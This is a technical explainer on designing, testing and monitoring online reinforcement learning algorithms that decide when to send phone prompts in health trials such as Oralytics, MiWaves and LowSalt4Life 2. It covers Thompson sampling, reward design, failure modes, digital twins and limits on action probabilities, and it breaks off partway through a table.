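# Planning and monitoring learning algorithms in health trials

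## How a learning algorithm works inside a health trial

An online learning algorithm is a program that makes decisions and revises its own decision rule as the results come in. Some health trials use one to decide repeatedly, for each participant, whether to deliver a treatment. The treatment is usually small, such as a message on a phone, and the aim is to send it only when it will help. Researchers have run such trials to encourage physical activity, manage weight and pain, help people take their medicines and reduce cannabis use. The algorithms mostly come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, measures the results and adjusts its later choices.

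In these trials, the learning algorithm is part of the treatment being tested, so its mistakes affect participants directly and also end up in the data researchers later use to judge whether the treatment worked. In the better-known "adaptive" trials, statistical rules instead change the experiment itself, for instance by dropping a treatment or changing the number of participants.

The running example here is Oralytics, an app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth well. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the app's trial, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024 and enrolled 79 people from dental clinics in Los Angeles. Each participant received an electric toothbrush with built-in sensors and took part for 70 days.

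Twice a day, an hour before the participant's usual morning and evening brushing, the Oralytics algorithm chooses whether to send a prompt. Each of these moments is a *decision point*, and a participant has 140 of them. The *action* is the option chosen, either a prompt or nothing. The *state* is the information the algorithm has about the participant at that moment. In Oralytics, it covers the time of day, how long the participant has brushed and how many prompts they have had over the past week, and whether they opened the app the day before. The *reward* is the measured outcome that the algorithm is designed to increase. The *policy* is the current rule, which takes a state and returns the probability of each action (the *action-selection probability*). An *update* recalculates the policy from the data gathered so far.

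The reward in Oralytics is the number of seconds of good brushing after the decision point, minus a penalty if the algorithm sent a prompt to someone who had already received many. Part of the penalty applies only to people who were already brushing well. A prompt can improve brushing that night but make the next week's prompts easier to ignore. The algorithm is a contextual bandit, a simple kind of learning algorithm that optimizes only the next reward, so the designers had to include this later harm in the reward itself.

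### One day and one week in Oralytics

Several pieces of software must work together to deliver a prompt. The *backend controller* passes data and actions between the sensors, the algorithm and the phone app. The algorithm runs as a separate service with its own database. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) report in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* that different teams maintain the controller, the algorithm and the app, and that an outside company supplies the toothbrush data.

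When a participant brushes in the evening, for example, sensors in the toothbrush record the session. Once the participant docks the brush properly, the record goes to a commercial cloud service, where the backend controller can collect it.

The next morning a scheduled job starts the algorithm's service, which requests the list of current participants and their latest brushing and app data from the controller. The service first looks up the state and action it stored the day before, attaches the reward that has now arrived, and saves all three as one row of a table. This matching is important because if a reward is attached to the wrong action, the algorithm will learn something false.

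The service then builds a new state for each participant for the day ahead and feeds it to the policy, which returns the probability of sending a prompt. The service draws the action at random with that probability, saves the state and the action, and sends a schedule of actions to the controller. The controller fills in the content of each prompt: a chance to win a gift, a chance to win one for a favourite charity, or a message about brushing. When the participant opens the app, it downloads the schedule, and the phone's notification system shows each prompt at the set hour. Because a participant may not open the app for days, each morning's schedule runs to the end of the 70 days. This is one of several fallback procedures that the team fixed in advance.

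On Sunday morning a second job runs the update, which recalculates the policy using every row in the table, from every participant since the trial began. The new policy is then used for all decisions for everyone until the following Sunday.

### Thompson sampling

The policy comes from Thompson sampling, a method for choosing well while still learning what works. Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues (2025) explain in *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* that the algorithm keeps a probability distribution for the expected reward of each action, draws one value from each distribution and takes the action with the highest draw. Actions that look better have the highest draw more often. An action that the algorithm has seldom tried has a wide distribution, so it still sometimes has the highest draw, and the algorithm keeps trying it until there is enough data to tell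 how well it works.

With only two actions this comes down to one number. Write Δ(s) for the extra reward that a prompt brings, on average, in state s. Then the probability of sending a prompt is

π(s) = P( Δ(s) > 0, given the data so far )

or in words: the algorithm sends a prompt with a probability equal to the chance, on present evidence, that prompting helps. Ghosh, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *MiWaves Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give the same reading of the classical method.

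A bell curve represents the evidence about Δ(s), and π(s) is the share of the curve above zero. The starting values published for Oralytics give an example for a morning decision about someone who has averaged about 90 seconds of brushing and has had prompts at half of the recent decision points. If this person did not open the app the day before, the curve at the start of the trial centres on zero, so π(s) is 0.5. If they did open it, the curve centres on 53 (in units of roughly one second of brushing) with a standard deviation of about 59, so π(s) is 0.82.

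Each Sunday's update moves the centre of the curve and tends to narrow the curve as rows of data accumulate. Suppose that after some weeks the centre has fallen from 53 to 10 and the standard deviation from 59 to 10. The probability is then 0.84, almost the same as before, although the estimated benefit has shrunk to about a fifth. Anyone who watches these probabilities on a dashboard needs to know that a high action-selection probability may mean either a large benefit or a small but well-established one.

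The Oralytics designers replaced the formula's hard cut at zero with a smooth S-shaped function that levels off before reaching 0 or 1, so the actual probabilities were less extreme than the original formula would give. The smooth function prevents a small difference in the data from switching the policy completely from one action to the other, so a repeat of the trial is more likely to produce similar policies.

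### The three trials

Most published work on monitoring learning algorithms in health trials comes from Oralytics and two other trials of phone prompts. All three used a form of Thompson sampling, but they differed considerably in what they measured and how often the policy changed.

MiWaves aimed to reduce cannabis use among people aged 18 to 25. Participants filled in a short check-in on their phones each morning and evening, and the algorithm then decided whether to send a message suggesting a way to change their habits. Ghosh and colleagues define the state using three binary variables: recent engagement with the app, time of day and recent cannabis use. The reward runs from 0 for someone who ignored the app to 3 for someone who completed the check-in and reported having thought about or used one of the suggestions.

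LowSalt4Life 2 was designed to lower salt intake in people with high blood pressure. In *Patient and Clinician Attitudes Toward Mobile Health Apps*, James, Krein and colleagues (2026) describe the app as combining location sensing with reinforcement learning. The app detected when a participant arrived at a grocery store or restaurant and could send a notification at that moment. The reward was 1 if the participant opened the app within 30 minutes and 0 otherwise.

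The trial's registry entry, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *LowSalt4Life*, lists an enrolment of 410. Half of the participants received the app without location-triggered notifications. The other half received notifications at a fixed probability of 80 percent for two months, after which a second random draw moved half of them to the personalised version. The learning algorithm was therefore designed to choose actions for about a quarter of the participants, some 100 people.

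| Trial | Purpose | Participants | Time in trial | Decision points | Policy update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oralytics | Better tooth brushing | 79 | 70 days | 2 a day | Weekly, on Sunday |
| MiWaves | Less cannabis use | 122 | 30 days | 2 a day | Daily, at 4 a.m. |
| LowSalt4Life 2 | Less dietary salt | 410, about a quarter with the learning algorithm | 6 months | Each arrival at a grocery store or restaurant, an expected 2–4 a week | 2 and 4 months after each participant's recruitment |

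The last column matters because it affects how long a faulty policy can stay in use. If an update goes wrong in MiWaves, the next scheduled chance to replace the policy comes a day later. In Oralytics it comes after a week, or 14 decision points per participant. In LowSalt4Life 2 a faulty policy could stay with a participant for two months. But with only two updates per participant, a person can inspect each one, which would be hard with daily updates. The LowSalt4Life 2 team had a data analyst review a report on every update.

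Only Oralytics rewarded its algorithm for the health behaviour itself, because a sensor in the toothbrush could time brushing. The other two trials had no comparable sensor for cannabis use or salt intake, so they rewarded their algorithms for engagement with the app as a proxy.

### Why a check before launch is not enough

Most machine learning in medicine uses a fixed model. A team trains it on old records, measures how accurately it predicts cases it has not seen, and then freezes it, so patients get the same model the team tested. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) reviewed the existing standards for such models in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* and found that most assume the model is frozen.

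An online learning algorithm updates its policy during a trial, so there is no fixed version to certify. A participant who stayed in Oralytics for 70 days was treated under about ten successive policies, and a participant in MiWaves under about thirty. Only the first policy in each trial existed at launch. A team can and should test the procedure that will produce the later policies, but it cannot inspect those policies in advance because they depend on data not yet collected.

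The later policies also do not stay close to the first. The starting values in Oralytics leaned towards prompting people who had opened the app the day before. After the trial, Trella and colleagues found good evidence that the algorithm had learned almost the reverse in two of the situations they examined. Prompts helped in the evening for people who had brushed poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app. They did not help in the morning for people who already brushed nearly well enough, had received more prompts and had opened it. A learning algorithm is meant to change its policy in this way, so finding no problems with the starting policy gives rather little assurance about the policy in force in week nine.

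Unlike a fixed model, which cannot affect the data it was trained on, a learning algorithm makes choices that help produce the data for its next update. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a feedback loop in which seemingly minor changes can cascade into large shifts in the data, people's engagement and the results.

In Oralytics, the loop runs through the number of recent prompts, which is part of the state and also enters the cost term in the reward. If a faulty update makes the policy send too many prompts this week, next week's states change and rewards fall, and the algorithm learns from participants whom its error has annoyed. If the policy sends too few, the table fills with rows in which nothing was sent, and the algorithm has little data from which to learn that prompts would have helped.

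Oralytics pooled all participants' data into a single model with a single policy because brushing data are noisy and 140 decision points are not many for learning one person's habits. Recorded brushing was zero at nearly half of the decision points. MiWaves and LowSalt4Life 2 pooled partially, using a shared component plus an adjustment for each individual. In both approaches, one participant's data affect the algorithm's decisions for the others.

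The algorithm also learns from data that are recorded wrongly. Suppose a software change caused one 120-second brushing session to be recorded as 120,000 seconds. The 72 Oralytics participants with usable data had 10,080 decision points in total, with an average of about 69 seconds of brushing at each. The single error would raise that average by 12 seconds. If the session followed a prompt, and prompts had been sent at half of all decision points, a plain comparison of averages would overstate the effect of prompts by 24 seconds. Every participant's next prompt would then depend on this inflated estimate.

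When Trella and colleagues re-ran the trial in simulation, the pooled algorithm achieved an average of 69.7 seconds of brushing, compared with 69.4 for an algorithm that learned about each participant separately. Pooling had also done better in experiments before the trial. A team that pools all its data, as Oralytics did, should at least weigh a gain of this size against the effort of protecting the shared data.

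Staff can watch the algorithm and correct problems by hand as they arise, but only to a limited degree. The US National Institutes of Health requires the trials it funds to register their design in advance, and the algorithm is part of the design. Every improvised change also makes it harder for other scientists to know which treatment the trial tested. The team therefore has to settle most of its responses before the first participant enrols.

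### Algorithm fidelity, and three ways to lose it

Trella and colleagues proposed *algorithm fidelity* as the standard that an online learning algorithm in a trial has to meet. They define it as the algorithm's responsibility to safeguard participants and to keep the data scientifically useful for analysis after the trial. (A program cannot be responsible for anything, of course. The people who build and run it carry both duties.)

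When a trial uses phone prompts, safeguarding participants mostly means sending a reasonable number of prompts. Too many can burden people and lead them to ignore the app and leave the trial, while with too few they miss the benefit they signed up for. Safeguarding also includes avoiding less obvious nuisances, such as software that drains the phone's battery.

The trial needs to record how the algorithm made each decision, because the algorithm does not treat everyone alike. If it sends most of its prompts to people who brush their teeth poorly, a simple comparison will show worse brushing after prompts than without them, even when the prompts help. Analysts can correct for this if they know the state and the action-selection probability behind each decision. Without those records, the trial may fail to answer its question, even if it protects every participant.

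The two duties can conflict. Oralytics kept every action-selection probability away from 0 and 1 to support the later analysis, so the algorithm sometimes took the action that looked worse. Few people would object to this when the action is a reminder to brush, but it would be a serious matter with a drug dose. The fidelity paper notes that trials with potentially harmful actions must first restrict which actions are available in a given state.

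Fidelity covers only what the algorithm causes or directly controls. For example, it is a failure of fidelity if the algorithm's service saves the wrong state for a decision, but an app crash is a problem for the people who maintain the app.

Such failures come in three main kinds. A *bad update* is one that fails, or that produces a wrong policy because of faulty data, code or arithmetic. For example, a number in the calculation grows too large for the computer to store, the calculation continues with a meaningless value, and the update gives every participant a policy that isn't based on anyone's behaviour. Because the policy changes in a single step at a known time, the trial team at least knows when to look for the problem.

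A *logging error* occurs when the system records a state, action, probability or reward wrongly, late or not at all. This can happen even when the policy is sound, and participants may not notice. In Oralytics, an engineering fault caused the data of 7 of the 79 participants to be saved incorrectly, so the team's later study of the algorithm used only the other 72. A logging error can also cause a bad update, as the 120,000-second brushing session would.

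*Policy drift* is a gradual change in the policy that participants' true responses do not justify. LowSalt4Life 2 shows how it can happen even when all the software works correctly. Early in the trial, opening the app in a grocery store was a fairly good sign that a participant was thinking about salt. After several months, a participant who has learned to pick low-salt food may do so without opening the app. The algorithm records a reward of 0, as it would for someone who had lost interest, and its next update may lower the probability of sending a reminder that still helps. Gonzalez and colleagues anticipated this. They accepted that the algorithm might send fewer messages than desired late in the study, since participants would by then be growing tired of notifications anyway.

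That was a reasonable trade-off for salt reminders, and the team made it knowingly. Unpredicted drift is harder to deal with, because no single update looks wrong and no record is missing. The monitoring guidelines that Trella and colleagues drew from Oralytics and MiWaves do not cover it. They define compromised learning only as a failure of the technology, such as malformed inputs, and explicitly exclude poor starting values and shifts in the population. A team that followed the guidelines exactly could expect alarms for many bad updates and logging errors, but might see none while the policy drifted for months.

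## Choosing and testing the algorithm before the trial

### A design that is hard to change

A team that discovers in week three that its algorithm learns too slowly usually can't fix it during the trial. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, call the design decisions in a registered trial a "one-way door". Changing the reward or model halfway through would make it less clear which treatment the trial had tested.

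The policy still changes at every update, but the procedure that turns data into a policy stays fixed: the reward, the state variables, the model, the starting values and the timetable. In ordinary software work, an engineer would adjust these by hand after seeing the first results, but in a trial, any adjustment the algorithm may need generally has to be in the code before the trial starts. Retuning algorithms by hand during a trial is also impractical because it doesn't scale, as Gazi, Gao and colleagues point out in *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)*.

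Fixing a bug during a trial differs from changing the reward, because the fix makes the software follow the original design rather than altering that design. During the MiWaves trial, the developers found that their code got the time of day wrong at decision points. Ghosh and colleagues report that the developers corrected the code, tested the correction and released it under a new version number while the trial continued.

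### Three criteria that pull against each other

In their 2022 guidelines, Trella and colleagues judge candidate algorithms by personalization, computability and stability. They adapted these criteria from the statistician Bin Yu's data science framework, in which the first criterion was predictability rather than personalization.

Personalization is the algorithm's ability to raise each participant's rewards. The average reward across all participants can be high even if the algorithm helps only the people who respond easily. The guidelines therefore add the 25th percentile of participants' average rewards, which tracks the worse-off quarter. They also add averages at several points in the trial to show how fast the algorithm learns.

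Computability covers whether the trial has the resources to run the algorithm. The data must arrive before the decision that uses them, the update must finish in time, and the available engineers must be able to build and monitor the system. The guidelines also include requirements for the later analysis under computability, including limits on the action-selection probabilities.

Stability means the algorithm runs without constant human attention and performs acceptably under a range of plausible conditions, since nobody knows beforehand how participants will respond.

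A richer state allows finer personalization but adds data that may arrive late. A more detailed model can describe people better but needs more data and fails in more ways. The guidelines give no formula for weighing one criterion against another. In the choices below, the three teams mostly gave up some personalization for an algorithm that would keep running.

### The reward

The Oralytics team first wanted to reward brushing quality. They dropped this in the 2022 design because the quality score arrived only if participants kept the toothbrush dock plugged in and brushed within a few feet of it. They used brushing time instead, capped at 180 seconds so that the algorithm wouldn't encourage overbrushing.

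Better sensors later made quality usable again. Trella, Zhang and colleagues, in *Reward Design for an Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, defined it as seconds of brushing minus seconds of excessive pressure, with the same cap. They also put numbers on the penalty for sending too many prompts:

- ξ₁, if the person's recent brushing averages above 111 seconds and they had prompts at more than about half of recent decision points;
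- a further ξ₂, for anyone who had prompts at more than about 80 percent of recent decision points.

The team provisionally set both ξ₁ and ξ₂ to 100. If someone brushes well and has had prompts at 85 percent of recent decision points, another prompt subtracts 200 from the reward, so even a perfect session yields 180 − 200 = −20. The algorithm would soon learn to stop prompting this person for a while.

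In LowSalt4Life 2, Gonzalez and colleagues considered asking participants what they had chosen to eat. They decided that the questions would burden participants, many answers would be missing and the rest might be inaccurate, so they settled for measuring whether participants opened the app. The 30-minute window was also a compromise, because a longer one would have included more app openings unrelated to the shopping trip or meal.

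### The model and its starting values

The model predicts the reward from the state and the action. For Oralytics, a *zero-inflated* model was a natural candidate because about 40 percent of brushing windows in an earlier study of 32 people contained no brushing. Such a model predicts separately whether someone brushes and for how long. The team expected it to outperform a plain linear model and tried both in simulated trials of 72 people, with three degrees of pooling. The table gives the average seconds of brushing in one of the four simulated environments, where people differed in their response to prompts.

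| Model | One participant's data | Groups of four | All 72 pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 99.8 | 101.3 |
| Zero-inflated | 100.0 | 100.5 | 100.8 |

The pooled linear model came first in all four environments, for the average participant and for the worse-off quarter. But it led the pooled zero-inflated model by only about half a second, and each average has a standard error of about 0.6 seconds. The simulation also gave the linear model the true amount of noise in the data, which it would have to estimate in a real trial. The more realistic zero-inflated model therefore seems to have brought no benefit. Pooling brought a much clearer gain of about four seconds for the linear model.

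With the two models so close, the linear one won on computability, because its update has a *closed form*, meaning that a fixed sequence of arithmetic gives the exact answer. Suppose the algorithm estimates a single number, the benefit of a prompt. Its starting belief (the *prior*) has centre m₀ and variance v₀, and the new data alone suggest a benefit d with variance v. Then

new centre = (m₀/v₀ + d/v) / (1/v₀ + 1/v)

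new variance = 1 / (1/v₀ + 1/v)

In the earlier Oralytics example, the prior for the person who opened the app the day before has centre 53 and standard deviation 59. If the first data give an estimate of −10 with the same standard deviation, the new centre is 21.5 and the new standard deviation is about 42. If no data arrive, the terms in 1/v are zero and the prior does not change. With several coefficients, the calculation is the same except that matrices replace the single numbers. The MiWaves team also chose a closed-form update because it requires no search that might fail to converge.

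The Oralytics model also uses *action centring*. It replaces the action (1 for a prompt, 0 for none) with the action minus the probability of a prompt. This difference averages zero in every state, so a poor model of how people brush without prompts does not bias the estimated benefit of prompting. Centring also means that some variables are needed only by the weekly update, instead of before each decision.

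The prior should be set with different data from those used to build the simulated participants. In early simulations, the Oralytics team used one dataset for both, so the algorithms had little left to learn because the prior already contained that information. For the reward design, the team took the prior from the study of 32 people and built the simulated participants from a newer study of 13.

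### Keeping a model from breaking on little data

LowSalt4Life 2 had a yes-or-no reward, so its team used logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes. Bayesian logistic regression has no closed-form update, so the software uses Markov chain Monte Carlo to randomly draw many plausible sets of coefficients. Gonzalez and colleagues consider the model broken if this produces no draws or if the chains of draws do not mix properly.

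*Separation*, which occurs when a state variable perfectly predicts the reward, is a common cause of trouble. Suppose a new participant opened the app on all three weekend visits and on none of three weekday visits. If β is the log-odds of opening the app at the weekend, the probability of opening it is 1/(1 + e^(−β)). The probability of three openings out of three is then 0.68 if β is 2, 0.98 if β is 5 and 0.9999 if β is 10. This probability keeps rising as β increases, so no finite value of β fits best. Ordinary fitting software increases β until it fails or reports an extremely large number, and a policy built on that number would treat three visits as near-certain proof that the participant will open the app at weekends.

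A *shrinkage prior* solves this by making large values implausible from the start. With a bell-curve prior centred on zero and a standard deviation of 1, the best value of β in the example is 0.88, which gives a probability of 0.71. With a standard deviation of 0.25, it is 0.09, which gives a probability of 0.52. The LowSalt4Life 2 team used a different family of priors, designed for separation, that also shrank coefficients. The shrinkage was much stronger for combinations of variables, such as a cold weekend evening, than for single variables, so it took more data to move the combination coefficients.

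*Partial pooling* protects individual estimates by keeping each participant's personal adjustment near zero until that person's data support something else. In a simple linear version, a person's own record gets the weight n/(n + k), where n is their number of visits and k depends on how noisy the visits are and how much people differ. If k is 20, the weight is 20 percent after 5 visits and 55 percent after 24. A new participant therefore starts with the group's policy and gradually moves towards a personal one.

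The team also limited the size of the model. With five yes-or-no state variables, a model with one coefficient for each variable and one for the notification has 6. Adding every pair of variables, and letting the notification's effect depend on each variable and each pair, brings the total to 31. (Gonzalez and colleagues count 50, but five variables form only ten pairs.) The team wrote rules that add such terms only when the data contain enough observations of the combination, up to a maximum, so the model could grow during the trial without anybody deciding when.

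### How often to update

Under ideal conditions, an algorithm learns fastest if it updates after every decision point. None of the three trials did this.

The 2022 Oralytics design used weekly updates because participants could receive a new policy only when they opened the app. In LowSalt4Life 2, at two to four visits a week, each participant would produce only 16 to 32 yes-or-no rewards in the eight weeks before the first update. An earlier update would probably have produced much the same policy. The team thought behaviour might change noticeably from month to month, but fitting the model monthly for every participant required too many resources.

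MiWaves could update daily because its closed-form calculation took little computing power and its data came directly from its own app (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024, *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*).

A team choosing an update schedule should work out how many new rewards will arrive between updates, how long each update takes to compute and how soon a new policy can reach the phones. Updating more often than these limits allow creates more chances for a bad update and adds little learning.

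### States that are missing or new

The simplest protection against late data is to leave out variables that will often be late. The Oralytics team wanted the evening decision to depend on that morning's brushing, but they dropped this variable because the data would arrive in time only if the participant opened the app in between.

LowSalt4Life 2 kept variables that could be missing and gave each an extra value, "Unknown". Some states were still absent from the model's data. If recruitment starts in summer, for example, the first updates include no data from cold days, so the model has no basis for a decision on the first cold day of autumn.

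Because every variable in this trial was a category, the team could list all possible states in one table and mark those the model could not handle. They then set rules for those states. If a value was "Unknown" and new to the model, the algorithm used the average probability over the known values. For any other new value, it used either that average or the probability for the closest known value, such as "cool" for "cold". Both rules are guesses, but the team chose them before the algorithm had to respond to a participant's phone. For numerical variables, Gonzalez and colleagues recommend adding a yes-or-no marker that records whether the value is missing.

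### The LowSalt4Life 2 simulation

Gonzalez and colleagues checked these choices by comparing three algorithms on simulated data. The "Simple" algorithm estimated one effect of notifications for all contexts. The "Complicated" algorithm always used the largest model, in which the effect could depend on every variable and pair of variables. The trial's algorithm enlarged the model according to the rules above.

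There were two settings. In the first, a notification raised the odds of opening the app by about half whatever the context. In the second, it tended to reduce openings on weekdays in the daytime among people who had not used the app lately, and to help at night, at weekends or among recent users. The team scored the algorithms by *cumulative regret*, the total shortfall in the chance of an app opening compared with a benchmark that takes the better action 95 percent of the time. (The trial capped the probability of a notification at 95 percent.)

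In the first setting, where context was irrelevant, the Simple algorithm had the lowest regret and the trial's algorithm, which used the adaptive model, came second, but the differences were fairly small. In the second setting, where context mattered, the trial's algorithm and the Complicated one did about equally well, and the Simple one did much worse.

The Simple algorithm and the trial's algorithm each ran on 50 datasets per setting. The Complicated algorithm ran on only five, because a single simulation took more than 14 days even with parallel computing. Its average is therefore much less certain, but the running time alone would have ruled it out for most trials. The simulations used the real trial's enrolment pattern, visit times and mix of contexts, so at least part of the published comparison must have been done after launch. A team still planning its trial would have to guess these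 details.

### Building a digital twin

Here, a *digital twin* is a simulated group of participants on which a team can test candidate algorithms. Gazi and colleagues describe how to build one for a just-in-time adaptive intervention, a treatment that adjusts its support to a person's current situation. Their twin represents a population instead of particular people, because the next trial will rarely enrol the same participants as the last.

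The team first draws a diagram of which variables affect which. It then gathers earlier data, fills the gaps between those data and the coming trial, builds a basic simulator, and makes variants of it to cover what the team doesn't know. After the trial, the team uses the new data to build the next version of the simulator.

Existing data can have large gaps. Nobody in the two earlier brushing studies received prompts, so the data showed only how people brush without them. For the 2022 simulations, the Oralytics team first fitted a single model to everyone, but the simulated people varied less than the real ones, so the team then fitted a separate model to each person. The team had to rely on expert judgement for the effect of prompts. The experts expected it to be no larger than the effects of ordinary factors such as the time of day, so the team used the average size of those effects.

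The variants should include problems the trial is likely to face. Ghosh and colleagues recommend varying the strength of the treatment effect, the differences between people, drift, missing data and delays. Gazi and colleagues add participants who drop out or lose interest, and warn against deleting them from the earlier data, since the next trial will have such participants too. For Oralytics, the twin also has to reproduce the late arrival of toothbrush data. A variant in which prompts have no effect is worth adding because it shows what the policy does when it has only noise to learn from.

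*Habituation*, the weakening of people's response to repeated prompts, takes a little more work to simulate. In the Oralytics reward simulations, when a person had received too many prompts, the team multiplied the effect of prompts by 0.8, 0.5 or 0 for a week, depending on the variant. The simulator then checked again, and the person either recovered or became even less responsive. In all three variants, an algorithm with no penalty for excessive prompts did worst, both on average and for the worse-off quarter.

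### What a twin cannot show

That last result is weaker than it looks because the simulated participants grew tired of prompts at exactly the thresholds that triggered the penalty (111 seconds of brushing, and prompts at half or 80 percent of recent decision points). The simulation shows that the penalty works if the team has guessed correctly when people tire, but it cannot test that guess. At least one variant should therefore make participants tire at a point the algorithm's designers did not expect.

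A twin can also rank algorithms correctly but misestimate the differences between them. In simulations before the trial, pooling all participants' data improved the linear model's results by four to six seconds. When Trella and colleagues re-ran the trial in simulation afterwards, the improvement was only 0.3 seconds. The algorithm had changed in the meantime, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

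Gazi and colleagues suggest several checks before launch, such as hiding some participants' data and testing whether the twin reproduces their general pattern. They acknowledge that true validation needs data from the coming trial, which arrive too late to improve the twin. For a treatment component unlike any used before, they recommend a real experiment. All their examples come from their own group's projects, and they leave testing whether each recommended step helps to future work.

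### Testing with real phones and people

A twin tests the learning method, but a trial also depends on servers, phones and participants charging their toothbrushes. Ghosh and colleagues recommend first running artificial data automatically through the whole system, then testing with small groups of real users. They also advise keeping the development, testing and live versions strictly separate to prevent unfinished code from getting into a running trial. Before launch, the team should re-run updates from stored data and confirm that the results match.

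The Oralytics team spent about a year on the software for its algorithm. Staff tried the system first, and then nine participants used it for 35 days. A single developer spent three weeks planning the MiWaves algorithm and three months building it. It went through two beta phases with 5 to 10 participants each.

Tests of this size can find faults that affect nearly everyone, but they often miss rare ones. The Oralytics pilot contained 9 × 35 × 2 = 630 decision points, and the full trial had about 11,000. A fault with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring at each decision point would have a 47 percent chance of appearing in the pilot, but would occur about 11 times in the trial. The pilot also lasted half as long as a participant's time in the trial, so it could not show what happens in the second half.

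Small tests also miss problems of scale. In the MiWaves trial, the algorithm and the backend controller shared one machine without separate memory allocations, and both eventually crashed. In Oralytics, the controller started ignoring some of the algorithm's requests when enrolment grew and the number of requests exceeded a limit. A test with simulated users at full enrolment might have caught both problems, and it costs far less than recruiting a larger pilot.

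### Deciding to launch

None of these teams published a minimum standard that an algorithm had to meet before launch. The list below combines their practices with tests for the gaps just described, and a "no" on any item is a reason to delay launch.

1. The protocol states the reward, state variables, model, prior and update times, and gives a reason for each.
2. In live tests, every state variable arrived before the decision that needed it, or a written rule supplied a substitute.
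3. The update returned a usable policy when given no data, one participant's data, perfectly separated data and a state it had never seen.
4. The chosen algorithm performed acceptably for the average participant and the worse-off quarter in every variant of the twin, including those with no effect, strong habituation, dropout and late data.
5. At least one variant contradicted the assumptions built into the algorithm.
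6. The complete system ran at full planned enrolment, on the machines that will run the trial, and each update finished well before the next decisions.
7. The pilot included several updates, as well as participants joining and leaving.
8. The team recreated every pilot policy exactly from the stored data.
9. Nobody adjusted the algorithm by hand during the final test. If somebody had to, the adjustment is now a rule in the code and the team has repeated the test.

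## Limits on the algorithm and fallback procedures

An algorithm that passes every test before launch can still learn a poor policy during the trial or fail to return an action when one is due. The three teams therefore limited the probabilities their algorithms could use and decided in advance what the system would do when the policy or its data were unavailable.

### Why the probabilities have limits

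In Oralytics and MiWaves, the probability of sending a prompt always stays between 0.2 and 0.8. In LowSalt4Life 2 it can't exceed 0.95.

The main reason is statistical. To measure the effect of prompts, an analyst compares what happened after prompts with what happened without them, and needs enough of both. Suppose the algorithm sends prompts with a fixed probability p at n decision points, and the reward has variance σ². About np decision points then have a prompt and n(1 − p) have none, so the variance of the estimated effect is

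σ²/(np) + σ²/(n(1 − p)) = (σ²/n) × 1/(p(1 − p))

| Probability of a prompt | 1/(p(1 − p)) | Decision points needed to match 1,000 at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 1,000 |
| 0.8 | 6.25 | about 1,560 |
| 0.95 | 21 | about 5,260 |
| 0.99 | 101 | about 25,250 |

The figures are the same for 0.2, 0.05 and 0.01. At a probability of exactly 0 or 1, one of the actions never occurs, so no amount of data can show its effect.

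Yao, Brunskill and colleagues (2020), in *Power Constrained Bandits*, start instead from the *power* a trial needs, which is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. They derive the smallest value of p(1 − p) that gives enough power. If that value is m, the limits are

p = (1 ± √(1 − 4m)) / 2

Let p be the probability of treatment and m the smallest value of p(1 − p) that gives the trial enough power. To detect a single average effect of d standard deviations with 80 percent power at the 5 percent significance level, m is about 7.85/(nd²), where n is the total number of decision points. MiWaves planned for 120 participants with 60 decision points each, or 7,200 in total, and its simulations used about 0.15 standard deviations as the low-effect case. That gives m = 0.048 and limits on p of about 0.05 and 0.95. If the true effect is half as large, the limits tighten to 0.26 and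 0.74, which is slightly narrower than the range MiWaves used. If m is above 0.25, the trial is too small to reach 80 percent power at any probability.

Trella and colleagues cite this work as the reason for the limits in Oralytics. The formula is only a planning guide for Oralytics because it assumes a fixed probability and constant noise. Yao and colleagues also run a separate algorithm for each participant, whereas Oralytics pools data from all participants.

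For the same precision, LowSalt4Life 2 needs more than three times as many decision points at its cap of 0.95 as it would at 0.8. This may have been acceptable because half of its participants received no location-triggered notifications, so the trial's main comparison was between groups. Oralytics and MiWaves had no such comparison group, so their only evidence on whether prompts work comes from the random choices the algorithm made for each person.

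Limits also keep the algorithm learning. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) sets a minimum probability for each action in an algorithm that sends physical activity suggestions, partly to keep the algorithm from getting stuck on one policy.

Limits on the prompt probabilities also reduce the harm from a bad update. If a faulty Oralytics policy wrongly favours prompts for everybody, a participant receives an average of about 11 prompts in the following week instead of 14. If it wrongly favours silence, the participant still receives an average of about 3. Individual participants can receive more or fewer than the average. At a constant probability of 0.8, a participant has a 4 percent chance of receiving all 14 prompts, so the team still has to check the number of prompts separately.

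### What the limits cost participants

When the data strongly favour one action, the Oralytics algorithm still takes the other at one decision point in five. Over 140 decision points, a participant could get the apparently worse action 28 times.

The average loss at each decision point is the minimum probability multiplied by the difference in outcome between the actions. If a prompt adds 10 seconds of brushing, holding its probability at 0.8 loses an average of 2 seconds, and holding it at 0.95 loses half a second. The regret scores that Gonzalez and colleagues reported leave out this loss because their benchmark also takes the worse action 5 percent of the time. Readers can use those scores to compare algorithms under the same cap, but not to judge whether the cap is worth the loss.

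Today's participants bear this cost mainly for the benefit of later patients.

### How the smooth function works

The simplest way to enforce limits is to calculate the probability as usual and cut it off at the edges. In early Oralytics simulations, Trella and colleagues raised anything below 0.1 to 0.1 and lowered anything above 0.9 to 0.9. For the trial they used the smooth S-shaped function instead. MiWaves used a function of the same family, for which Ghosh and colleagues give the numbers:

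ρ(x) = 0.2 + 0.6 / (1 + 5e^(−21x))

Here x is a possible benefit of a prompt, on the MiWaves reward scale of 0 to 3. The algorithm describes the plausible benefits with a bell curve and sets the action-selection probability to the average of ρ(x) over that curve. Since ρ(x) is always between 0.2 and 0.8, the average is too.

| Benefit of a prompt (x) | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
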